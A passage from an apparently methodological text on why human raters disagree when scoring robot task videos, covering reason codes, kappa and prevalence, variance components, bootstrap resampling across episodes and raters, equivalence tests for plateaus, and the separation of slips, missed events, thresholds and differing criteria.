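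Context could also make an item more ambiguous. "Bank" and "money" became harder to rate when the example sentence was about someone sitting on the bank of a river, probably because workers had been thinking of a financial bank. Chen and Zhang regard this as a real increase in uncertainty, not a failure of the method.

They also simulated a targeted approach, in which the most ambiguous tenth of items got context and the most disputed tenth got guidelines. This lowered average disagreement about words by 8.7% and the average ambiguity of comments by 6.4%, but the reductions were not significant. Targeting makes sense for improving labels at low cost, but an experimenter who wants to find out why people disagree needs to try both context and guidelines on every episode. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether the change they didn't try would have worked just as well.

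The measures from these text tasks don't transfer directly to missing evidence and unclear criteria in robot ratings. A rater may give a wide range because the video doesn't show the grip force, or because "carefully" is vague and several scores seem defensible. Chen and Zhang describe word similarity as only vaguely defined, and the new guidelines widened people's ranges for the most disputed word pairs even though the evidence was the same. A narrow range doesn't prove that the evidence is good, since a rater who simply assumes the grip was gentle will feel no need for a wide one.

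### Asking for the reason

Asking raters "What did you base your answer on?" and "What would change your answer?" can also help explain a verdict or a wide range. The table shows how three raters might answer these questions after watching the same video of the cup.

| Best guess | Acceptable answers | Based on | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No water spilled | Seeing a spill |
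| Yes | Yes or no | The grip looked gentle | The gripper force |
| No | Yes or no | There is a small dent | A rule about dents |

The first two raters agree, but for different reasons, and a force trace could make them disagree. The second and third both accept either answer, but one needs a fact and the other needs a decision about the criterion. Recording only the raters' verdicts and the answers they would accept would not show these differences.

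Moll and colleagues let their oncologists mark the documents they had relied on, but didn't require it. A robot study should require raters to say what they relied on, and can also ask them to mark the moment in the video that decided their judgement. In BOT-Scale, one group labelled what went wrong in the robot videos, such as a bad grasp or a collision, and eight other people scored quality. This keeps the labelling from influencing the scores, but it doesn't show which faults a rater noticed or cared about.

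Asking raters for reasons can change how they judge. For example, a checklist that mentions dents may persuade someone that dents matter. Gailit and colleagues discouraged their raters from explaining their scores because they wanted an overall impression. One compromise is to collect all the verdicts first, then ask for reasons on a sample of episodes, with an open question before any checklist. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so the stated reasons are worth comparing with what the raters do when the evidence changes.

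### Reason codes

A reason code is a label for why people disagreed about an episode. It is useful here only if it distinguishes missing evidence from an unclear criterion, and codes designed for another purpose may not do that.

In Moll and colleagues' study, the two oncologists gave the same answer to 326 of the 500 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and sorted the disagreements among them into five categories. One category, "ambiguous question or evidence", covered both insufficient or unclear records and questions with more than one defensible interpretation. The peg with the hidden tip and the cup with the visible dent would both fall into this category. It accounted for ten of the 143 cases (7.0%), but the published figures don't separate problems with the records from problems with the question.

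In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) recorded each cause of disagreement separately. They gave crowd workers nearly 45,000 questions about images, each with ten answers that were not all the same, and asked them to tick every reason for the differences. The nine reasons included a low-quality image, a good image that doesn't contain the answer, and a good image with a valid question that can be interpreted in more than one way. Five workers judged each question, and a reason counted if at least two of them ticked it. Ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, and careless or spam answers to about 1.1%. Most questions had three reasons, so a robot study should also allow several codes per episode.

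Even with separate codes, people may choose the wrong one. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, re-examined questions labelled ambiguous and found that for many of them, the image lacked the information needed to answer. They applied a stricter test, counting a question as ambiguous only if people had in effect answered different questions. For one image, some people had named a species and others a colour. Annotators grouped the existing answers by the question each one addressed, then rewrote the question for each group. Only 307 of the 1,249 examples the researchers had picked as likely to be ambiguous passed this test.

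The same method could work for robots. Someone could group the raters' reasons for an episode and write the question that each group seems to have answered, such as "Did anything spill?" and "Is the cup undamaged?" Comparing reasons can reveal an ambiguity that raters may miss if asked about it directly, because a person who takes "carefully" to mean "without spilling" may never notice that the word has another reading.

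*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language annotation, divides the sources into the data, the task and the annotators, and points out that they can interact. A coding scheme for robot episodes needs something from each group:

- The evidence condition didn't show a decisive fact.
- The evidence showed the fact, but a rater missed or misread it.
- Raters knew the same facts and applied different readings of the criterion.
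- A rater made a slip or used the scale differently.

At least two people should assign the codes independently, without knowing which evidence condition the answers came from. Even careful coders will sometimes disagree. In a pilot for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on average 73.5% of the time about whether a question was ambiguous. Researchers can also check the codes against later ratings. If raters still disagree about an episode after receiving the fact they asked for, either something else also divided them or they couldn't use the fact.

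## Measuring whether agreement rose

Suppose one group of raters judges 100 episodes from video, and another group judges the same 100 from the full state. Subtracting one agreement figure from the other may not show whether the second group agreed more, because the figures also depend on how many episodes the raters passed and how much the episodes seemed to differ. Other raters might also have produced a different gap.

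### Kappa and uneven verdicts

Suppose two raters judge whether the peg is seated in each of 100 episodes. They agree on 90, and each is the stricter rater in five of the other ten. Their kappa then depends on how the 90 shared verdicts divide into passes and fails.

| Verdicts | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
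| Uneven | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the uneven case, each rater passes 90 episodes and fails 10. By chance, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the episodes and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Better evidence can change the mix of passes and fails. Raters who can't see the tip of the peg on video may give the robot the benefit of the doubt and pass nearly every episode. If a depth reading then shows that half the pegs stopped short, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.80, even though the raters still disagree about ten episodes. If the video instead made many well-seated pegs look as if they had stopped short, the depth reading could lower kappa from 0.80 to 0.44, again with no change in the number of disagreements.

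The lower kappa does carry some information. In the uneven case at least one rater failed 15 episodes, and both failed only five of them, so the raters seldom agreed on which pegs were not seated. Two further measures make this visible:

positive agreement = 2 × (both pass) / (2 × (both pass) + disagreements)

negative agreement = 2 × (both fail) / (2 × (both fail) + disagreements)

Both are 0.90 when the verdicts are even. When they are uneven, positive agreement is 0.94 and negative agreement only 0.50.

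*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from real data. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". Positive agreement was 94% and negative agreement was 22%. The researchers then changed the split of agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements the same, which raised kappa to 0.77.

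Some adjusted measures ignore the mix of verdicts. The simplest doubles the raw agreement and subtracts 1, which gives 0.80 for both versions of the peg study. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such measures alongside kappa, not instead of it, and warn against comparing kappas from data with different mixes of verdicts. The mix can differ between two evidence conditions in the same study, so a robot study should publish all four counts for each pair of raters (both pass, both fail, and each kind of disagreement). Readers can then see whether kappa changed because the raters disagreed less often or because they passed fewer episodes.

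### Splitting the spread into components

Scores on a scale allow a more detailed analysis. *Generalizability theory* divides the spread in a set of scores into *variance components*, each due to one source. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed-effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, describe the standard version, in which people perform tasks. For robot episodes, each score is a sum of five parts:

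score = overall average + episode + rater + rater-by-episode + repeat noise

The episode part is how far everyone's scores for one episode lie above or below the average. The rater part is how generous one person is across all episodes. The rater-by-episode part covers stable differences between raters on particular episodes, as when one person always marks down a dented cup and another never does. Repeat noise is the change in score when the same person rates the same episode again.

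Suppose people rate the robot's carefulness from 1 to 7, and the components, in squared points, come out as follows.

| Component | Video | Full state |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Rater | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rater-by-episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeat noise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the episode component divided by the total. It rises from 0.40 to 0.60 for two reasons. Episodes that looked alike on video turn out to differ in force, so the episode component grows. People also stop guessing about the force, so their answers vary less from one viewing to the next. Either change alone would have raised reliability to 0.50.

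The rater-by-episode component stays at 0.5, so people who disagreed about particular cups for lasting reasons still disagree by as much as before. An experimenter who looked only at the reliability would miss this. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) describes the *beholder index*, which has the same weakness. One version of the index is the rater-by-item component divided by the sum of that component and the item component. In the robot example it falls from 0.38 to 0.29, again only because the episodes differ more. Comparing the components themselves is safer, provided that people use the scale in the same way in both conditions.

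Estimating the rater-by-episode component requires repeat ratings, because if each person rates each episode only once, a lasting disagreement cannot be told apart from a slip. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had one score for every combination of its four factors, so it had to treat the highest-level interaction as error. Bruder and colleagues avoided this problem by having 62 people rate 330 recordings of singing and speech twice, in sessions no more than 14 days apart. The hidden repeats in a robot study serve the same purpose.

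Even with repeats, the components don't explain why people differ. The rater component may reflect a stricter standard or just a habit of avoiding high scores, and *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) treats it as ambiguous for this reason. When raters watch video, the rater-by-episode component can also include lasting differences in what they assume about hidden facts. For example, one rater may always assume that a fast arm means a hard grip.

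Whether the rater component belongs in the calculation depends on what the scores are for. If a developer only wants to rank episodes, a rater who scores every episode one point lower doesn't change the ranking, so the component can be left out. The generalizability coefficient is then 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44 on video and 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 with full state. If the developer needs to know whether an episode reached a 5, the rater's generosity matters, and including the component gives coefficients of 0.40 and 0.60. Averaging over eight raters divides every component except the episode component by eight, which raises the second pair of coefficients to 0.84 and 0.92 and makes the difference between the two conditions look much smaller.

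All these coefficients fall when the episodes differ little, as probably happened when Genua and colleagues looked only at successful executions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.60 for one quality of AI models and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, not to poor agreement between raters. A similar effect appeared when Xue and colleagues compared four automatic scorers with the average human ratings of their robot videos. When they kept only the 505 successful episodes, the average within-task correlation fell for every scorer, from 0.79 to 0.59 for the best and from 0.45 to 0.06 for the worst. A study that compares evidence conditions should therefore report the episode component for each condition.

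The experimenter should estimate every component separately for each condition. The standard model assumes that noise is the same everywhere. Rast and Clayson use brain-activity recordings to show that this assumption can mask real differences in measurement quality. In the robot example, it would hide the drop in noise from 0.5 to 0.1. Pass/fail verdicts need a different model, which assumes an unseen continuous score behind each verdict. *Assessing method agreement for paired repeated binary measurements administered by multiple raters* (2018) describes such a model for two measuring methods, with a separate reliability for each.

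### Ear surgery rated by hand and on video

Frithioff, Frendø and colleagues (2023), in *Are Video Recordings Reliable for Assessing Surgical Performance?*, used this approach to compare physical and video rating of mastoidectomy, an operation on the bone behind the ear. Eighteen trainee surgeons each performed two or three operations on 3D-printed models and one on a human cadaver. Three experts scored the finished results with an established assessment tool, both by physically examining the bone or model and by watching video recordings.

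| Measure | Physical | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa (range) | 0.60 (0.55–0.69) | 0.58 (0.53–0.62) |
| Generalizability coefficient, 3D-printed models | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Generalizability coefficient, cadavers | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The experts agreed about equally well in both media. But the combination of rater and medium accounted for 8.1% to 9.1% of the variance, because changing the medium affected some experts' scores more than others'. Suppose one expert marks more harshly on video and another more generously. Agreement within each medium can stay about the same, but comparing the first expert's video score with the second's physical score adds a disagreement unrelated to the surgery. Frithioff and colleagues advise assessors to use only one medium.

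That advice is sensible for robots too. If some raters watch live and others watch video, a study shouldn't pool their scores as though they came from one condition. When the same people rate in both conditions, the model should also include a rater-by-condition component. Otherwise the analysis will count a rater's change of standard between conditions as something else, such as noise.

The similar kappas are much harder to apply to robots. The experts judged a finished result, which can be examined at length, and not how the surgeon worked. A person watching a robot carry a cup has to judge a movement that is over in seconds. The experts also had specialist training and an established assessment tool, whereas raters asked whether a robot was "careful" may have neither. The study is good evidence that video can preserve what experts need to assess this finished operation, but it doesn't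 show that live and video raters of a moving robot would agree equally well. Three experts are also a small sample of possible raters.

People rating a robot can agree perfectly when the outcome is clear enough. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of endoscopic robots, an external evaluator's verdict from video matched the outcome recorded live in all 546 scored trials. Kappa was 1.00, so more evidence could not have raised agreement on that question.

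### Resampling episodes and raters

Any rise in agreement could be due to chance in which episodes and raters were in the study. A common way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. The simplest version draws individual ratings, which is a serious mistake here because ratings of the same episode, or by the same person, are not independent.

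Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten people each rate 100 episodes once on video, with the variance components given above. Rater-by-episode differences and repeat noise now merge into one component of 1.0. The variance of the overall average score is

0.8 / 100 + 0.2 / 10 + 1.0 / 1,000 = 0.029

and its standard error is the square root of that, 0.17 points. Drawing single ratings treats the data as 1,000 independent scores. It gives a variance of about 2.0 / 1,000 = 0.002 and a standard error of only 0.04, so the experimenter would think the average was four times as precise as it is. Most of the real uncertainty comes from having just ten raters. Using 1,000 episodes with the same number of raters would reduce the standard error only to 0.14.

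Owen's alternative draws episodes and raters separately and keeps the ratings that the drawn raters gave to the drawn episodes. In this example it gives a standard error of 0.18, which is slightly too large but far closer to the correct value. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for data of this kind. Agreement is a more complicated statistic than a simple average, and Owen points out that a method that fails for a simple average can't be trusted for more complicated statistics.

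To find an interval for a change in agreement, the experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the original 100, with replacement. Some will appear more than once and some not at all. Use the same draw for both evidence conditions.
2. Draw the raters in the same way. If each condition had its own group, draw from each group separately. If the same people rated in both, use one draw for both.
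3. Calculate agreement in each condition and subtract.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval.

A drawn sample can include the same rater twice, and the two copies will agree perfectly. With ten raters, about a tenth of the pairs match a rater with themselves, which would raise an agreement of 0.60 to 0.64. The calculation should skip these pairs. Even then, the interval can't be trusted for very small panels. With three raters, one draw in nine contains the same person three times and leaves no pair to compare.

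According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), the method also overestimates the variance, by a factor of about three, when neither rows nor columns have any overall effect and only their combination matters. A comparison of two conditions may come close to this case, because much of the effect of an easy episode or a generous rater cancels out when the same episodes and people appear in both. The interval will then be too wide, making it harder to establish either a rise or a plateau.

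Even a carefully calculated interval can be wide. Kowalska and colleagues report a kappa of 0.6 for both eyes of the dogs together, 118 eyes in all, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.79. If kappa is 0.5 on video and 0.6 with full state, a study of that size may be too small to show whether agreement rose.

### Establishing a plateau

To show that agreement stayed level, the experimenter has to show that any change is too small to matter. A rise that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this, since a small or noisy study can easily miss a real change. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain how to use an equivalence test for this purpose.

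The experimenter sets bounds on a negligible change, say 0.05 in either direction, then tests separately whether the data rule out a rise larger than 0.05 and a fall larger than 0.05. If both tests succeed at the usual 5% level, the two conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided.

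The table shows four possible results of adding the force trace.

| Change in agreement | 90% interval | Conclusion with bounds of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.07 to +0.11 | Inconclusive |
| +0.01 | −0.02 to +0.04 | Plateau |
| +0.03 | +0.02 to +0.04 | Real rise, but negligible |
| +0.15 | +0.08 to +0.22 | Agreement rose |

The first two changes are almost the same size, and neither is significant. Only the second supports a plateau, because the force trace in the first study might have raised agreement by a tenth.

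The bounds should come from the question the study is meant to answer. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. If acid in the muscle were the cause, acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units, so they suggest bounds of 0.1. A result inside those bounds would be evidence that acid isn't a sufficient explanation. Bounds for a robot study can be set the same way. If raters agree on 60% of verdicts from video, and half of their disagreement comes from not knowing the grip force, then a usable force trace should raise agreement to about 80%, as long as they read the criterion alike. A result inside bounds of 5 percentage points would comfortably rule out a rise that large. The experimenter should fix the bounds before seeing the results, because almost any result can be called negligible if the bounds are wide enough.

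Bruder and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare levels of agreement. They correlated each listener's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and had decided in advance that 0.1 was the smallest difference worth detecting. Agreement was equivalent for lullabies (0.51) and opera (0.49). They had also predicted equivalent agreement for speech addressed to adults and to infants, but it was clearly lower for adults (0.36) than for infants (0.54). The tests accounted for uncertainty from sampling listeners but not from sampling singers. Resampling both would probably have given wider intervals.

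Establishing a plateau can take a large study. Suppose the change in agreement varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.03 even if raters add no uncertainty, and the 90% interval extends 0.049 on either side of the observed change. The interval then stays within 0.05 of zero only if the observed change is almost exactly zero. With 400 episodes, the interval extends about 0.025 each way, which leaves room for a small observed change. With fewer episodes, some comparisons will probably be inconclusive.

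A plateau established in this way still has several possible causes, and an unclear criterion is only one of them.

### Results for each episode

Agreement can also rise for one kind of episode and fall for another, so that the changes cancel out overall. In this invented study, one group sees the front video, and the other sees the video from every camera and the sensor records.

| Kind of episode | Number | Agreement, front video | Agreement, all evidence |
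|---|---|---|---|
| Grip force hidden, clearly hard or gentle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shallow dent on the far side of the cup | 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Clear success or failure | 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The overall agreement figure would pass any equivalence test that had enough data, even though the extra evidence settled most disputes about force and started new ones about dents that the front camera had hidden. The experimenter should choose categories such as force and dents before seeing the ratings, because anyone who searches 100 episodes for a pattern will probably find one.

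A table or chart of single episodes should show how many people chose each verdict, not only how well they agreed. If six out of ten raters pass an episode on video and four out of ten pass it with full state, agreement is the same in both conditions (21 of the 45 possible pairs of raters match), but the majority has changed from pass to fail. With only ten raters in each group, a shift of two votes on one episode could easily be chance, so it is safer to look for shifts that recur across similar episodes.

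Listing the disputed items can also show what they have in common. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether simulated photographs of solar installations and vehicle repairs met written requirements. One requirement was a photo of car damage from "about an arm's length". The study treated camera distances between 1.5 and 3 metres as a grey zone and did not score AI models on photos whose verdict depended only on such a zone. It also dropped the question of whether licence plates were acceptable, because people disagreed about plates that were small but legible. A study of disagreement could instead keep such cases and plot agreement against camera distance or plate size. If people agree at both ends of the range and split in the middle, they probably differ over where to draw the line.

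## Finding out why agreement stopped rising

Suppose one group of raters judges 100 episodes of the robot carrying the paper cup, using footage from three cameras, and any two of them agree on an average of 74.5% of the episodes. A second group also gets the sensor records and agrees just as often. An equivalence test rules out a change of more than five percentage points, so agreement has reached a plateau. Raters who all understood "carefully" in the same way could also produce these figures, so the plateau doesn't show that the word is unclear.

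### How much disagreement slips can cause

Imagine that every rater has all the facts and the same idea of careful handling, but slips and gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

Another fact about the cup wouldn't help these raters, because they already know enough to answer correctly. Even modest slip rates lower agreement noticeably.

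| Slip rate | Agreement between raters | Repeat consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 15% | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 20% | 0.680 | 0.680 |

One rater's two answers to the same episode differ by chance as often as two raters' answers do, so repeat consistency equals agreement here. If consistency on the hidden repeats is also near 0.745, the experimenter can explain the plateau without lasting differences between raters.

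But raters also produce this pattern when they can't see a fact and guess afresh each time. The experimenter can tell guesses from slips by looking at which episodes people change their minds about. Guesses should cluster in episodes where a decisive fact is hidden, while slips should also turn up in easy episodes, such as one where the robot crushes the cup flat.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) makes a similar distinction for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the paper attributes to indirect language in the texts. In later batches, agreement fell because confusion grew across all pairs of labels. The paper takes this as a sign that the annotation process was getting worse, including that people were labelling with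 little thought.

Now suppose that repeat consistency is 0.95 while agreement is still 0.745. If *c* is repeat consistency, the slip rate is

(1 − √(2*c* − 1)) / 2

which gives 2.6%. With so few slips, raters who had the same settled opinion of every episode would agree 95% of the time. In fact they disagree about 25.5% of episodes, and slips explain only about five of those percentage points. To account for the rest, two raters must have different settled opinions on about 23% of episodes.

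*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports a similar pattern in people's ratings of how alike two AI-written responses were. When people rated a pair again, their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Yet different people's scores correlated at 0.69 for similarity of form, 0.47 for overall similarity and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. These two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that people had stable and somewhat different ideas of what counts as similar meaning.

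Stable differences between raters don't necessarily mean that the criterion is unclear, because one rater may miss dents on the far side of the cup every time.

Memory can also make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose the raters who slip 15% of the time remember 80% of their first answers and simply repeat them. Their repeat consistency is then

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.745 = 0.949

although they have no lasting differences at all. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, which concerns studies of people reading images, recommends a different random order at each viewing and considers a gap of seven weeks adequate. An experimenter who can't wait that long could compare repeats after short and long gaps. If consistency falls as the gap grows, memory was probably propping it up.

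### A fact that is still missing

The raters may still lack a fact that matters to them, such as how strong the cup is after the robot releases it. The experimenter can look for such a fact in raters' answers to "What would change your answer?" and then supply it for some of the episodes. For cup strength, the experimenter could squeeze the cups afterwards and report the results. If agreement then rises, it had stopped rising because the evidence given to the raters left out that fact.

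High agreement and consistent repeat judgements don't rule out a missing fact. *StrideWorld* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that generate a video of a scene while a user steers a camera through it. Ten people watched 160 of these videos, with the commands shown underneath, and judged whether the camera moved stably according to them. Pairs of raters agreed 95% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.87. Of 82 repeated judgements, 81 were identical.

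Wang and colleagues compared these judgements with an automatic score. For a route made up of several commands, the score depends on how close the camera ended to a predicted place. That place is calculated from how far the model moved the camera in its first steps. They measured how well the score matched the judgements using the AUC, which is the chance that a video most raters considered good has a higher score than one most considered bad. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

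The AUC was 0.88 for all 160 videos but 0.71 for the 62 routes that the camera completed without stalling. Wang and colleagues explain that a single video doesn't show the predicted endpoint, so raters judged whether the camera moved steadily along the way. On those 62 routes, a measure of the error at each step matched the raters' judgements better, with an AUC of 0.82.

The raters followed their instructions, which defined a good video by steady movement in the commanded direction. Their ratings were reliable, but they didn't measure whether the camera reached the right place. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) similarly warns that annotators can agree while all interpreting the guidelines in a way their author didn't intend.

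In another part of the study, the same ten people saw two completed routes side by side, with the final frames enlarged, and judged whether the routes ended at the same place. A score for how well the two endpoints matched the predictions now had an AUC of 0.83. Pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time, and 95 of 100 repeated judgements were identical. The question also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the final frames. Agreement and repeat consistency were slightly higher for the single videos, where the endpoint was missing, so neither figure would have revealed that it was missing.

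### Visible but not noticed

People can look straight at something and not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

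Eye tracking can help show at what stage a rater made an error. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine classified the nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. The radiologists never looked at about 30% of them, looked at another 25% for less than 0.6 seconds, and looked at the remaining 45% for longer but still didn't report them. Kundel and Nodine treated the short looks as failures to recognise a nodule and the long ones as errors of judgement. But *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that a single time cutoff may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

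For the cup, even a perfect record of where people looked would leave some doubt about why they answered as they did. A rater who stares at a dent for two seconds and answers "careful" may not have recognised it as a dent, or may have decided it didn't matter.

Missed events may be more common in longer videos. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two trained annotators independently examined each of 914 AI-generated videos of robots handling objects. The table shows their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, on whether a video contained any failure.

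| Length of clip | Number of clips | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 619 | 0.77 |
| 15 to 40 seconds | 165 | 0.71 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 95 | 0.67 |
| Over 80 seconds | 35 | 0.63 |

Lapses of attention could explain the decline. Some failures are very brief, such as a robot hand passing through a cup for a fraction of a second, and a longer clip gives people more chances to miss one. But these annotators viewed each clip more than once, replayed suspicious moments in slow motion, and spent about 24 times the clip's length reviewing it.

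Most of the long clips also showed two-armed robots filmed from above, so the task or the view may have been harder to judge. Longer clips probably contain failures more often too, which by itself can lower kappa. The last figure is also imprecise, because only 35 clips ran over 80 seconds. Even if half of them contained a failure, a 95% interval would extend about 0.26 on either side.

Researchers could test whether raters missed events by showing a second group the same long videos with certain moments marked. If the markers raise agreement, the first group had probably overlooked something. Researchers should also mark ordinary moments, since otherwise raters would take a marker as a sign that something had gone wrong. They could also cut long episodes into short clips, but this removes context that some judgements need.

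It also helps to know whether people miss the same things every time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked 20 people to look for a letter T among many Ls and showed them each of 300 displays twice. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of targets a person misses on the first and second viewings, and P₁₂ the share missed both times. If the misses are random, P₁₂ should equal P₁ × P₂. If the person always misses the same targets, it should equal the smaller of P₁ and P₂. For a mixture, the share of targets that the person can't find at all is

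*d* = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

Suppose a rater watches 100 videos with a visible dent in the cup twice and misses 15 dents each time. If the misses were random, the rater would miss the same dent both times in about two videos. If the rater instead misses ten dents both times, *d* is 0.0775 / 0.80, or about 0.10, which suggests that the rater can't find about 10% of the dents and misses about 6% of the others by chance. A second look would catch most of the random misses, but the rater would need a better view or someone to point out the dent to catch the recurring ones.

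In the letter search, *d* was not significantly different from zero, so the misses were almost entirely random. But the letters were white on a plain grey background. Li and colleagues note that targets are much less clear in many real searches, such as those of mammograms and airport baggage. A shallow dent in a paper cup may also be less clear than the letters were.

### Lack of skill

A rater may notice a peak in the force trace without knowing what it means. The control question about newtons shows whether people can read the trace, but judging how the robot handled the cup may take more experience than reading a number. Comparing skilled and unskilled raters on the same episodes can help show whether experience makes a difference. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally* distinguishes "discriminating" items, on which skilled annotators make far fewer errors than unskilled ones, from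 "ambiguous" items, on which both groups are equally prone to error.

If machinists agree about whether a peg is seated and novices don't, the novices probably need training. If machinists disagree as often as novices do, lack of skill is a less likely cause, though machinists trained in different workshops may have learned different rules.

Agreement can depend heavily on who the annotators are. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) asked annotators to find arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, and the paper attributes most of the variation to who was on the team. An experimenter who had hired only a team with low agreement might have blamed the guidelines. Repeating the richest evidence condition with a second panel guards against that mistake.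 Higher agreement in the second panel wouldn't prove that the first lacked skill, since its members might have interpreted the guidelines differently.

Raters can also overlook instructions that already settle a case. In *RoboGaze*, annotators could mark a failure as unresolved if none of the 30 categories seemed to fit, and they did so 73 times. Senior annotators reviewed these cases and found that the existing rules settled 52 of them. They relabelled another nine as normal behaviour or annotator error. Only 12 fell outside the categories, so most of the apparent gaps in the criterion came from annotators misapplying it. Before calling a criterion unclear, its author should check whether the instructions already settle the disputed episodes.

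### Different thresholds

Raters may see and care about the same things but use different cutoffs. Eye doctors have studied this problem in retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of premature babies. They classify the blood vessels in eye images as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus", depending on how wide and twisted the vessels are. Babies with plus disease usually need treatment.

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues had six experts classify 34 images. The mean weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for neighbouring categories, was only 0.27. The experts also compared the images in pairs and chose the more severe one. The rankings from these comparisons had a mean correlation of 0.84, so the experts largely agreed about which eyes were worse. In a companion paper, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found that each of eight experts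 consistently rated the disease as more or less severe than the others did, as if each had a personal cut-off.

A robot study could likewise show people two episodes and ask in which one the robot was more careful. If two raters disagree about which episodes pass but rank them in nearly the same order, they probably have different thresholds for passing. If one rater ranks an episode with a dented cup below one with a fast movement, and the other does the reverse, they care about different things.

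More evidence may not make people's thresholds more alike. In *Variability in Plus Disease Diagnosis using Single and Serial Images*, Cole, Park and colleagues (2022) had seven ophthalmologists grade 15 cases from single images and from series of three successive images. More than half of the doctors changed their grades when they saw the series, but grades still varied. Doctors who tended to give severe grades often gave even more severe ones. The study was small, and successive images also show whether the disease is getting worse, which may have changed what the doctors were judging.

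Raters may apply different thresholds because the instructions don't set one, in which case the criterion is underspecified. But the same pattern can appear when the wording is precise. Suppose the instructions say that a dent deeper than 2 mm counts, and one rater consistently overestimates depth. Both raters will rank the cups alike but disagree about those near the limit. Giving them the measured depth should end that disagreement. If the instructions set no limit, the measurement would not settle how deep is too deep.

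### Different criteria

When people apply different criteria, their answers should be stable and follow from what each person thinks the question means. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this by giving each rater a personal correct answer:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation of item *j*, and δᵢⱼ is rater *i*'s lasting departure from it. The model separates this departure from the rater's errors, so it represents a rater who thinks dents are harmless differently from one who thinks they matter but often misses them, even if both give the same verdicts.

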